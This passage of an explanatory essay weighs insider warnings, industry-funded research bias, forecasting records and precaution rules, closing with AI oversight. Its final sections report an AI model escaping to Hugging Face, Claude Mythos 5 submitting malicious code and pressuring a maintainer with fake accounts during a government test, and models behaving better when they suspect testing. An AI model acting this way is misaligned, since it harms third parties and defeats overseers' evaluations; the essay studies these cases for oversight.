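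The researchers also chose only cases that the Justice Department had taken up and that had ended in a payment, so the interviews can't show how many accusations were false or how people fared when their cases failed. For the same reason, the $3 million median overstates what someone could expect when deciding whether to sue. If one suit in five succeeded, the chance of winning $3 million would be worth $600,000 on average.

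Some of the employees' answers depend less on how they judge their own motives. Of the 22 employees, 16 noticed the conduct after starting a new role, ten as new hires and six after a promotion. Newcomers may notice practices that their colleagues have come to accept. This is a reason not to dismiss an AI researcher such as Jacob Coxon just because he had spent four months at Anthropic, although the drug employees were reporting present conduct and much of his warning concerned the future. Internal complaints are also useful because they often leave emails that a journalist or court can ask to see.

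### How far conclusions follow the money

Most biased research involves no whistleblower and no crime. Goldman cites a 1999 paper by Mark Friedberg and colleagues on economic analyses of new cancer drugs. The analyses reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when non-profit organisations paid for them, and 5% of the time when drug companies did. Deciding whether a drug is worth its price leaves more room for judgement than counting heart attacks. Part of the gap may be innocent, because companies have good reason to pay for studies of the drugs they expect to do well.

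*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers on the subject. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would too. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often, which makes those conclusions less reliable than the results.

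The usual checks on a trial's quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored trials did as well as others on most of these checks, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment.

Cochrane's comparison has a weakness, which is that companies and universities often study different drugs for different illnesses. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, compared trials that addressed the same question. Across 2,725 trials they found no clear overall effect of commercial funding. When they looked separately at trials in which the funder could have influenced the design, analysis or reporting, those trials exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average (3% to 21%). If a treatment really cut the odds of death by 20%, such a trial would typically report a cut of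 about 30%:

**0.80 × 0.88 = about 0.70**

Andreas Lundh worked on both reviews, so the weaker result did not come from a rival trying to discredit the first. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger ongoing project covering 4,936 trials. Its preliminary estimate is that commercially funded trials exaggerate intervention effects by about 10%.

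Both kinds of comparison can be right. Comparing trials of the same question removes any bias from the choice of question, and companies may gain much of their advantage through that choice. The results also suggest that readers should ask what control the funder had, as well as who paid. The Americans whom Barrios and colleagues surveyed had the same instinct.

### How honest data can mislead

A company can bias a trial without making up data. Medical Xpress (2017) lists several ways sponsors can influence a study, from the choice of research question to the "spin" in the conclusions. The paper *Negative pressure wound therapy* adds the choice of an unsuitable comparison. For example, a company could test its painkiller against too small a dose of a rival drug and truthfully report that its own worked better.

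Singh told the senators that in 1997, before Vioxx went on sale, Merck's staff discussed by email how to design studies so that the heart attack risk would not be evident. Letting patients take aspirin might have hidden the risk, but aspirin irritates the stomach, so it would also have hidden the drug's main advantage.

Withholding results can do even more damage. In the earlier example of an unbiased study, a positive result was 80% likely if the effect existed and 5% likely if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 16. Now suppose a company runs ten trials like that on one drug and publishes only the successes. The chance that a useless drug passes at least one is:

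**1 − 0.95¹⁰ = about 40%**

A drug that works would almost certainly pass at least one of the ten trials, so for a reader who learns only that the drug has passed a trial, the likelihood ratio is about 1 divided by 0.4, or 2.5. The reader should be far less impressed by the published paper, even though everything in it may be true.

### Registering the test in advance

Trial registration deals with this problem without requiring anyone to judge the company's motives. Before the first patient joins, researchers record in a public database what they will compare and measure. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had skipped this step, and a 2007 US law required companies to register most drug trials and post the results. A reader who finds ten registered trials and one published success can ask what happened to the other nine, and if all nine failed, the drug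 almost certainly doesn't work.

Registration lets outsiders see when someone has changed a trial's question or withheld the results, but it doesn't prevent a badly chosen question. To check the results, other researchers need the data, which companies share much less readily than their plans. Of the 409 industry-funded trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 359 had the full plan available, but only five had openly available data. Results favoured the sponsor in 89% of the 409 trials. Some of that success must reflect good drugs, since these were among the most cited trials in medicine, but without the data an outsider can't tell how much.

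### The equivalent for tests of AI

An AI company that publishes a safety report on its own model is in much the same position as a drug company reporting its own trial. It can also mislead people with true statements in the same ways.

| Method | In a drug trial | In a safety test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy comparison | Testing against too small a dose of a rival drug | Calling a model safer than the last one when both are dangerous |
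| Weak test | Following patients for too short a time to see the harm | Giving the model too little time or too few tools to show a dangerous ability |
| Missing failures | Publishing one success out of ten trials | Testing several versions and reporting only the one that passed |
| Moved target | Changing the main outcome after seeing the data | Raising the threshold for danger after a model has crossed it |

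AI companies already publish safety frameworks that are somewhat like trial plans, describing in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what the company would do about them. But a company can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitments to pause, and a framework rarely commits the company to a fixed list of tests. Like journal articles, the safety reports that companies publish when they release models don't show readers what was left out.

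In a closer equivalent to registration, a company would have to file a dated plan with an outside body before testing began. The plan would list the tests, the versions of the model, the number of attempts and the results that would prevent release. The company would then have to account for every test in the plan. Publishing the tests beforehand could help someone train a model to pass them, so the outside body might keep the plan sealed until testing ended.

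Such a register would also need a rule that the plan specify which changes to a model require new tests. Medicine doesn't need this rule because a pill's ingredients stay the same after its trial, but a company can alter a model after release.

Even without a register, a journalist can ask a company that announces a reassuring result how many tests it ran and where it wrote down beforehand what would count as failure. An alarming result from the company's own tests needs less questioning, because the company had a strong reason to look for a more favorable explanation first. For example, Merck paid for both trials that did most to discredit its own drug Vioxx.

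## How often have insiders' warnings and forecasts been wrong?

Jeffrey Wigand, Harry Markopolos, David Graham and David Franklin all warned of something real, but their cases are weak evidence of how often insiders are right. People remember these four because documents or later events supported what they said, and are much less likely to remember whistleblowers whose accusations don't hold up.

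This selection effect can make a mostly mistaken group look reliable. Suppose 1,000 insiders raise an alarm and 100 of them are right. If half of those who are right become famous, and 1% of those who are wrong do, there will be 50 famous true warnings and nine famous false ones:

**share of famous warnings that are true: 50 ÷ 59 = about 85%**

Someone who knew only the famous cases would think insiders were right 85% of the time, when the true figure was 10%. Finding the true figure requires counting all the warnings, including the forgotten ones.

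### Counting all the reports

The US government publishes two counts that seem usable as denominators for an error rate. One covers qui tam suits, which whistleblowers file under the False Claims Act. They filed a record 1,297 in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The government investigates each suit before deciding whether to join it, and has usually joined fewer than a quarter.

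That share doesn't measure how many of the accusations are true. The government may turn down a well-founded suit because the sum is small or its lawyers are busy, and the whistleblower can then continue alone. Suits that whistleblowers continued alone brought in $2.29 billion of the $5.34 billion recovered in qui tam cases that year, or 43%, according to TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*. The coalition campaigns for whistleblowers, but the figures come from the Justice Department.

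The amount of money recovered under the False Claims Act is also a poor guide to how many accusations were true. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that six cases produced nearly 60% of the year's recoveries, and that judgments worth more than $2.8 billion in three of them are under appeal.

We can infer little about how many suits are well founded from the government's decisions to join them. Suppose, as an invented example, that it joins 22 of every 100 suits and 95% of those are well founded. If 10% of the other 78 are also well founded, the overall share is about 29%. If 60% of them are, it is about 68%.

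The other count covers tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips and awards to 48 people, or fewer than two per 1,000 tips. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the tips, and excluding those raises the figure to about three per 1,000.

This figure is an even worse measure of how often tips are true. The SEC pays only for original information, given voluntarily, that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. A true tip therefore earns nothing if it concerns a $200,000 fraud or if the staff ignore it. One whistleblower qualified in 2025 but received no money because the SEC had not collected any. Cases also take years, so most of the 48 people probably sent their tips long before 2025. Markopolos would have counted as an unsuccessful tipster for more than eight years, until Madoff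 confessed.

### The year-2000 computer problem

Some famous warnings that were disputed or false also came from people with a stake in them. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, published the article "Doomsday 2000". Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. De Jager earned money lecturing on the problem, and other consultants earned far more fixing it. The US Commerce Department estimated the cost to the country at about $100 billion.

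Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, as people would expect if the Y2K repairs had worked or if the danger had been exaggerated. If a quiet new year was 90% likely in the first case and 95% likely in the second, it favoured exaggeration by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06.

Places that made few Y2K repairs provide better evidence. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries and small organisations that had done little also had few failures, and that much of the spending was therefore unnecessary. Martyn Thomas, a computer scientist who led Y2K work for the consultancy Deloitte, maintains that the repairs prevented a disaster. Defenders of the repairs point out that countries that started late relied less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already corrected elsewhere. Thomas has an interest in defending his past work, but his argument can be assessed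 without trusting him.

Some Y2K faults escaped repair. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The Y2K bug was therefore real, but nobody knows how much damage it would have done without the repairs. Engineers could demonstrate the bug before 2000 by setting a computer's clock forward, but they had no such test for predictions that power, banking and transport would fail together.

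### Andrew Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. The parents of eight linked the start of the symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield told reporters that he favoured separate vaccines.

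Andrew Wakefield didn't tell readers that he was working for a lawyer who was preparing to sue the MMR vaccine's makers. The journalist Brian Deer revealed in 2004 that £55,000 of legal aid money had gone to the research, and later that Wakefield had personally received more than £400,000. Some of the 12 children in the study had come to him through the lawyer or anti-vaccine campaigners, so they were a selected sample.

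Even an honest series of 12 cases would have been weak evidence without a denominator. Suppose 600 vaccinated children a year first show signs of autism during the 12 months after the injection, at times that have nothing to do with it. The number who would do so within two weeks is:

**600 × 14/365 = about 23**

Parents would naturally suspect the vaccine in those 23 cases. To find out whether they were right, researchers had to compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. A 2002 Danish study of more than 537,000 children did this and found no higher risk of autism among the vaccinated. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, after Britain's medical regulator found he had acted dishonestly.

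Wakefield and Markopolos both hoped to gain from their accusations, so their stakes don't explain why only one was right. Independent records confirmed Markopolos's claim, while independent studies refuted Wakefield's. Wakefield's false alarm lowered vaccination rates in Britain to about 80%, and measles returned.

### How AI insiders' forecasts have turned out

Ball's article opens by claiming that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Jones accuses the industry of crying wolf and lists failed predictions, including Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of a person on Mars within ten. These two predictions were not warnings and were not about AI. The AI warnings on Jones's list, about lost jobs and loss of control, mostly have no dates, so nobody can say whether they have failed or could still come true. Statements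 that named a date or a particular system are a better test of insiders' accuracy.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, best supports the charge that insiders cry wolf. OpenAI withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news and spam, then released it in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By 2026 anyone could download far more capable models, and GPT-2 looked harmless. OpenAI had admitted when it withheld the model that it was unsure of the decision, so the decision was more a precaution than a forecast. OpenAI was wrong about the danger of GPT-2, but it did identify a real kind of harm, since Ball himself lists fraud and deepfakes among AI's real dangers.

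Dario Amodei made a more exact forecast in March 2025, when he said AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed. That October, Amodei said it had come true at Anthropic, but he had not limited the forecast to his own company. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he was right about the direction but too early for the world at large.

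Only one of the five forecasts the ledger had settled by September 2026 was marked correct. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon replace radiologists and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site lists "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most, so this 20% success rate isn't the industry's average.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He later started an investment fund that profits if AI grows as he expects. A two-year scorecard named after his essay, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rated three of his main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Spending on AI had grown even faster than he expected. He was wrong that freely downloadable models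 would fade, since the best were only three to six months behind the leaders. Revenue was below his projection of about $100 billion a year. As of December 2026, his central forecast still had a year to run.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He described heavy investment in ever larger language models and wrote that in 2026 "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned". That has held up well, although assistants arrived earlier than he expected. He also expected AI to make propaganda much more powerful, but Second Thoughts quotes an acknowledgement that it "hasn't been as effective as feared". Kokotajlo had not yet joined OpenAI when he wrote the scenario, so its successes are evidence of his judgement, not of the value of inside knowledge.

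In April 2025, after leaving OpenAI, he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. They said it was somewhat faster than their median forecasts. They have graded it twice. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had scores on a programming test rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%:

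**share of the predicted gain that occurred: 2.5 ÷ 13 = about 19%**

OpenAI's annual revenue, on the other hand, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Graders can disagree about loosely worded forecasts. The group judged its description of AI in 2025 as working "more like employees" to be fairly accurate, but AI Forecast Ledger marked Sam Altman's similar prediction for that year as missed.

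By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was at 70–90% of the predicted pace. They admitted that China had not combined its AI projects as the scenario described, and called their prediction of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error. In the spring, an outside grader, *AI 2027 Tracker*, had counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Excluding the nine that were too early to test, the share was 27 of 44, or 61%.

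The comparison changed in November, when METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week study of Anthropic. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports METR's estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025. METR guessed that AI itself now caused about 80% of the speed-up. AI's contribution alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast:

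**1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72**

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down.

Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%, so whether they foresaw it depends on which of their forecasts a listener counts. The estimate is also uncertain, because METR's figure of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, and the 80% was openly a guess. In the public version, METR removed the evidence that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, so readers have to take that claim on trust.

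Other forecasters draw different conclusions. FutureSearch, whose staff found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, now considers many of its predictions "scarily close" to reality. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of AI replacing human researchers in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

### Sceptics and forecasting panels

Sceptics have also made checkable mistakes. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could soon answer questions about such situations. Two months later Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". AI has become far more capable since, though his complaint that chatbots state falsehoods confidently has held up better. Jones wrote on October 8, 2026 that there was no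 evidence of AI improving itself. Four weeks later METR's report provided some evidence of it, though people still direct the research.

Forecasting panels are a stricter test than individual sceptics because they record probabilities in advance. A 2022 tournament asked 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters, about threats to humanity and nearer-term events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to AI developments that later happened.

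| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Actual scores on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual scores on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored in the same way as the coin tosses in Huang's simulation, where 1 is perfect, the Olympiad forecasts did very badly:

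**superforecasters: 1 − (0.023 − 1)² = about 0.05**

**specialists: 1 − (0.086 − 1)² = about 0.16**

The specialists were less wrong, but both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. These four errors may also have had a single cause, since anyone who underestimated language models would have made all of them. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

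Later panels also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In November 2025 the median expert on *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, by 2040. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the panel put the chance by 2030 at only 20%. Within a year AI had helped to solve two. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November.

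An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so this result alone would not discredit the panel. It is stronger evidence because other forecasts erred in the same direction. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035. Their question was stricter, though, because it required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

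Forecasters even underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a February 2026 summary in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the forecasting test ForecastBench by 2028. By that summer, several systems had probably matched superforecasters on the test, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, disputes how much the test proves.

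The errors went in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents predicted a best score of 88% on the programming test mentioned above, but the actual best at the end of the year was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had a reason to welcome this result, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow. His comparison supports giving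 some weight to company leaders' predictions about what AI will soon be able to do, while allowing more time than they predict.

None of these records gives a single score for insiders. The State of AI Report graded 69 of its own yearly forecasts and counted 33 (48%) as correct. Whether that is a good record depends on how difficult the questions were. Huang similarly argues that a very able scientist who attempts only the hardest problems may have a worse record than a mediocre colleague.

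### Does accuracy about capabilities support forecasts of catastrophe?

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. This is the most direct test of whether insiders who were right about AI's speed are more believable when they say it could kill everyone. But only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, so people who are accurate about AI in particular could still be more accurate about its dangers.

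Being right about AI's speed supports only part of a forecast of catastrophe. Suppose a listener sees a 20% chance that AI far more capable than people will arrive within ten years, and a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it did. The events of 2026 then persuade the listener to raise the first figure to 80%:

**before: 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%**

**after: 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%**

The estimate has quadrupled, but more evidence about speed can't raise it above 10% while the second figure stays the same. Insiders would reply that speed affects the second figure too, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on course to align an AI that could replace their researchers. Their argument is reasonable, but accurate forecasts of test scores and revenue don't show that it is correct.

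Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, as saying that people had long named the Riemann Hypothesis as the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. If so, the proof is evidence that AI progress may speed up further, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable AI would do.

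Forecasts about AI's behaviour are more relevant to that question. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that he and other computer scientists used to say there would be warning signs before AI took over the world, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and that the time to panic would be when those signs appeared. He thinks they now have, and objects to sceptics who keep choosing new ones. *AI 2027 Tracker* finds that some of the risks in the AI 2027 scenario have arrived before the abilities that were supposed to produce them.

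These events should raise a listener's estimate of the risk, because people named them in advance as things that would be less likely in a safe world. The size of the increase depends on the details. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation that the break-in at Hugging Face happened because OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that its operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. The incident is therefore good evidence that models will sometimes do what their makers forbid and that companies make serious mistakes, but weaker evidence that people couldn't regain control.

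### Reporting conduct and predicting the future

Most of the tobacco, finance and drug-company whistleblowers reported past conduct, which leaves records and other witnesses. Such conduct is also common enough that someone with the right data could estimate how many of these accusations are true. Some statements by AI insiders also describe past conduct, such as David Robinson's account of the training run that OpenAI was slow to stop, and the whistleblowers' track record is a fair guide to those.

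Warnings of human extinction concern a future event that has never happened, so they have no comparable base rate. Every earlier prediction of human extinction has failed, but nobody would have survived to record a success. Even waiting would settle little. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that an insider who gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is right, and that a sceptic who gives 1% is. If the decade passes safely, the likelihood ratio for the insider's view is:

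**0.90 ÷ 0.99 = about 0.91**

The listener's confidence in the insider would fall only from 50% to about 48%.

The year-2000 problem is closer to the AI case than tobacco or Madoff, because it also involved experts with a stake in the matter warning of an unprecedented event. If governments and companies act on the AI warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may argue for decades about whether the precautions were necessary. But programmers in the 1990s knew what the fault was and when it would cause failures, and they could test their fixes on a spare computer.

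## What should be done about a warning that cannot yet be checked?

A lawmaker who can't tell whether AI will cause a catastrophe still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing is one of the choices. Lawmakers can act on a warning without believing it, just as most people who insure their homes against fire expect never to have one.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule links the probability of a harm to the price of guarding against it:

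**take the precaution if the probability of harm > its cost ÷ the loss it would avert**

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a loss of 100 units. Where the loss would otherwise have happened, the measure averts 50 units on average, so:

**threshold = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 2%**

If a measure costs 1 unit and halves the risk of losing 100 units, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 2%. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10%, and a researcher who gives the survey median of 5% should therefore both accept it, even though they disagree about the danger. A sceptic who says 1% should refuse. If the measure cost 4 units, the threshold would be 8% and the researcher should refuse it too. If it cost 1 unit but cut the risk by only a tenth, the threshold would be 10%. An argument about AI policy may therefore be about what a measure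 would cost or whether it would work, even when it seems to be about the danger.

The rule gives no useful answer when the loss is enormous and the probability tiny. If the loss were 100 million units, the threshold for the original measure would fall to one in 50 million, and anyone could justify almost any demand by describing a big enough disaster. But nobody can tell a chance of one in 50 million from one in 50 billion. The precaution might also have some tiny chance of causing a disaster itself, for instance by giving the lead to a less careful company, so both sides of the comparison are guesses. This is a good reply to someone who says that even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction justifies a ban, but not to Hubinger, whose figure is about as large as the risks that people insure against.

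Precautions can also hurt people. Thabo Mbeki said he withheld AZT because of its dangers, but the drug reduces the chance that a pregnant woman with HIV will pass the virus to her baby. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine after Andrew Wakefield's warning also thought they were being careful. A slowdown in AI might delay a medicine, and nobody could identify the patients who died waiting for it. Those deaths should count against the precaution. If counting them raised the first measure's downside from 1 unit to 5, its threshold would rise from 2% to 10%.

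People with a stake in the outcome may also propose precautions that suit them. Hashim thinks that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could rule out stronger regulation later. If he is right, the bill has a large drawback not stated in its text. The rule itself works the same way whoever proposes the measure, but the proposer usually supplies the estimates of the measure's drawbacks and how well it would work. A lawmaker should get a second set of estimates from someone the measure would hurt.

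### Who decides how much risk is too much?

No formula can tell people how much to give up to avoid a loss. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder separates questions like this from factual ones. The public should have a say in how confident we must be that a vaccine works before offering it, and in how much to sacrifice today to limit climate change, but it shouldn't vote on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet or whether Covid vaccines prevent infection. The first two questions depend on values, and scientists have little special training in those.

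An AI researcher may know better than a voter whether the chance of catastrophe is closer to 1% or 10%, but is no better placed to judge whether a 1% chance is acceptable. This is true whether the researcher wants to stop AI development or continue it.

Schroeder argues that scientists who have consulted the public may overrule it only when its judgements deny people's equality, such as a proposal to doubt black patients' reports of pain while accepting white patients' reports. The majority's authority comes from the equality of citizens, so it can't extend to denying that equality. Strong disagreement isn't enough, because deferring to the public means accepting some judgements one disagrees with. Nor is a grave moral error enough, because scientists would disagree about which errors were grave, and their own values would end up shaping the results. This leaves AI company staff very little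 room to overrule voters whom they consider reckless or timid.

Under Elizabeth Anderson's tests, laypeople assess the experts and leave the science to them. The political theorist Melissa Lane argues that when the experts themselves are uncertain, citizens sometimes have to engage with the experts' claims as well, and that good habits and institutions can help them do it. Neil Levy would object that novices are bad at judging technical claims, but his objection is weaker here because much of a decision about precautions isn't technical. A voter who can't interpret a test result can still ask whether a measure could be reversed if the fear proved groundless, and who would pay for it in the meantime.

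### Why checking can come before banning

Checking for a danger usually involves a much smaller loss than banning its source, so a weaker warning can justify a check. Suppose that banning a new AI model would lose 20 units of value, and would certainly prevent a loss of 100 units if the model was dangerous. A ban is then worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 20%. A lawmaker who puts it at 5% shouldn't impose one, since doing nothing would lose 5 units on average, compared with 20 for a ban.

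Now suppose that inspectors could examine the model first for half a unit. They would raise an alarm 90% of the time if it was dangerous and 10% of the time if it was safe:

**chance of an alarm: 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%**

**chance of danger after an alarm: 0.045 ÷ 0.14 = about 32%**

**chance of danger after a clean result: 0.005 ÷ 0.86 = about 0.6%**

An alarm would take the lawmaker past the 20% threshold for a ban, and a clean result would leave them well below it. The average cost of inspecting first, including unnecessary bans and missed dangers, is:

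**0.5 + (0.14 × 20) + (0.005 × 100) = 3.8 units**

This is less than the 5 units for doing nothing and the 20 for an immediate ban. With these invented figures, an inspection is worthwhile once the chance of danger is above about 3.4%, far below the level needed to justify a ban. The lawmaker should skip the inspection and ban the model at once only if the chance is above about 67%.

However, the inspection has to be good. If dangerous models often recognised the test and behaved well, so that inspectors caught only half of them, inspecting first would cost 5.4 units on average, and the lawmaker would do better to skip the inspection. An inspection is also wasted if the company can release the model whatever the inspectors find, or if officials don't follow up the answers, as happened with Madoff.

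Inspectors can check some of the things a ten-year forecast depends on, such as whether a model tries to avoid being switched off or whether a company's alarms work, even though they can't check the forecast itself.

### Guerrero's proposals for better testimony

Inspectors and the experts who advise lawmakers have their own interests, so checking a warning still requires trusting people. Guerrero doubts that non-experts can solve this problem by themselves and therefore looks for institutions that could make experts more trustworthy or easier to assess.

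One approach is to tie an expert's rewards to results that non-experts can see. A lawyer on a contingency fee is paid only if the client wins, and patients can sue a doctor whose treatment falls below accepted standards. Guerrero observes that when this works, the client hardly needs to trust the expert. The approach fails if nobody can see the result, or if the reward depends on the wrong one. Some executives whose pay depended on the share price committed fraud to raise it. Similarly, an AI company that paid its safety staff a bonus for every month without a reported incident would give them a reason not to report incidents.

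Congress has begun to consider using liability in this way. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company that expected to pay for such accidents would have a reason to estimate their likelihood accurately. Because no one could sue after human extinction, liability does much less to improve estimates of that risk.

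Guerrero's most ambitious proposal is a "Database of Experts". It would hold each person's credentials and work history, as complete a record of their successes as possible, and evidence about their integrity, such as whether they had hidden unfavourable results or sold their opinions. Experts, their clients and others could submit entries. Someone would check these for accuracy, and named people could mark them as confirmed or contested. If an expert refused to be listed, or contested everything in their file, that would be a reason to doubt them. A file on an AI forecaster could include every dated prediction the person had made, including those they no longer mention.

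The database would need a neutral organisation to run it and funding that didn't corrupt it, and Guerrero acknowledges that critics have raised similar worries about Wikipedia and the Better Business Bureau. It would also provide little information about experts in fields that are too young to have a record of success, or where experts can't agree on what success is, and both problems apply to forecasting AI catastrophe.

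The database would also make it possible to choose experts at random. Guerrero suggests picking, say, a hundred qualified people by lot and reporting the balance of their views. If 30 of the hundred thought a new model too dangerous to release, the share among everyone listed would probably be between 21% and 39%:

**margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) = about 9 percentage points**

A random draw prevents anyone from picking experts for their opinions, but Guerrero accepts that it can't help much if everyone in the field has the same bias. If the database listed only people who build AI models, the sample would reflect whom the companies choose to hire. The people who decided whom to list would strongly influence the answer.

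### How outsiders can check AI companies now

Outside evaluators test some models before release. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that these evaluators are well placed to notice if a company reports only some of its results, sets up a test so that it understates what a model can do, or misleads a regulator. The public sees less than the evaluators do. For example, METR left some of the evidence out of its published study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

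Governments can also do the testing. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. During one of its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. It said that no harm resulted, and in October it published an account of the incident, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

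The institute then ran the scenario again with changes, which a journalist relying on leaks could not have done. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test didn't make attacks rarer. The report was awkward for the institute as well as for Anthropic, which makes it more believable. Its findings on newer Claude models are harder to interpret, because those models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. They may behave worse when they don't suspect a test.

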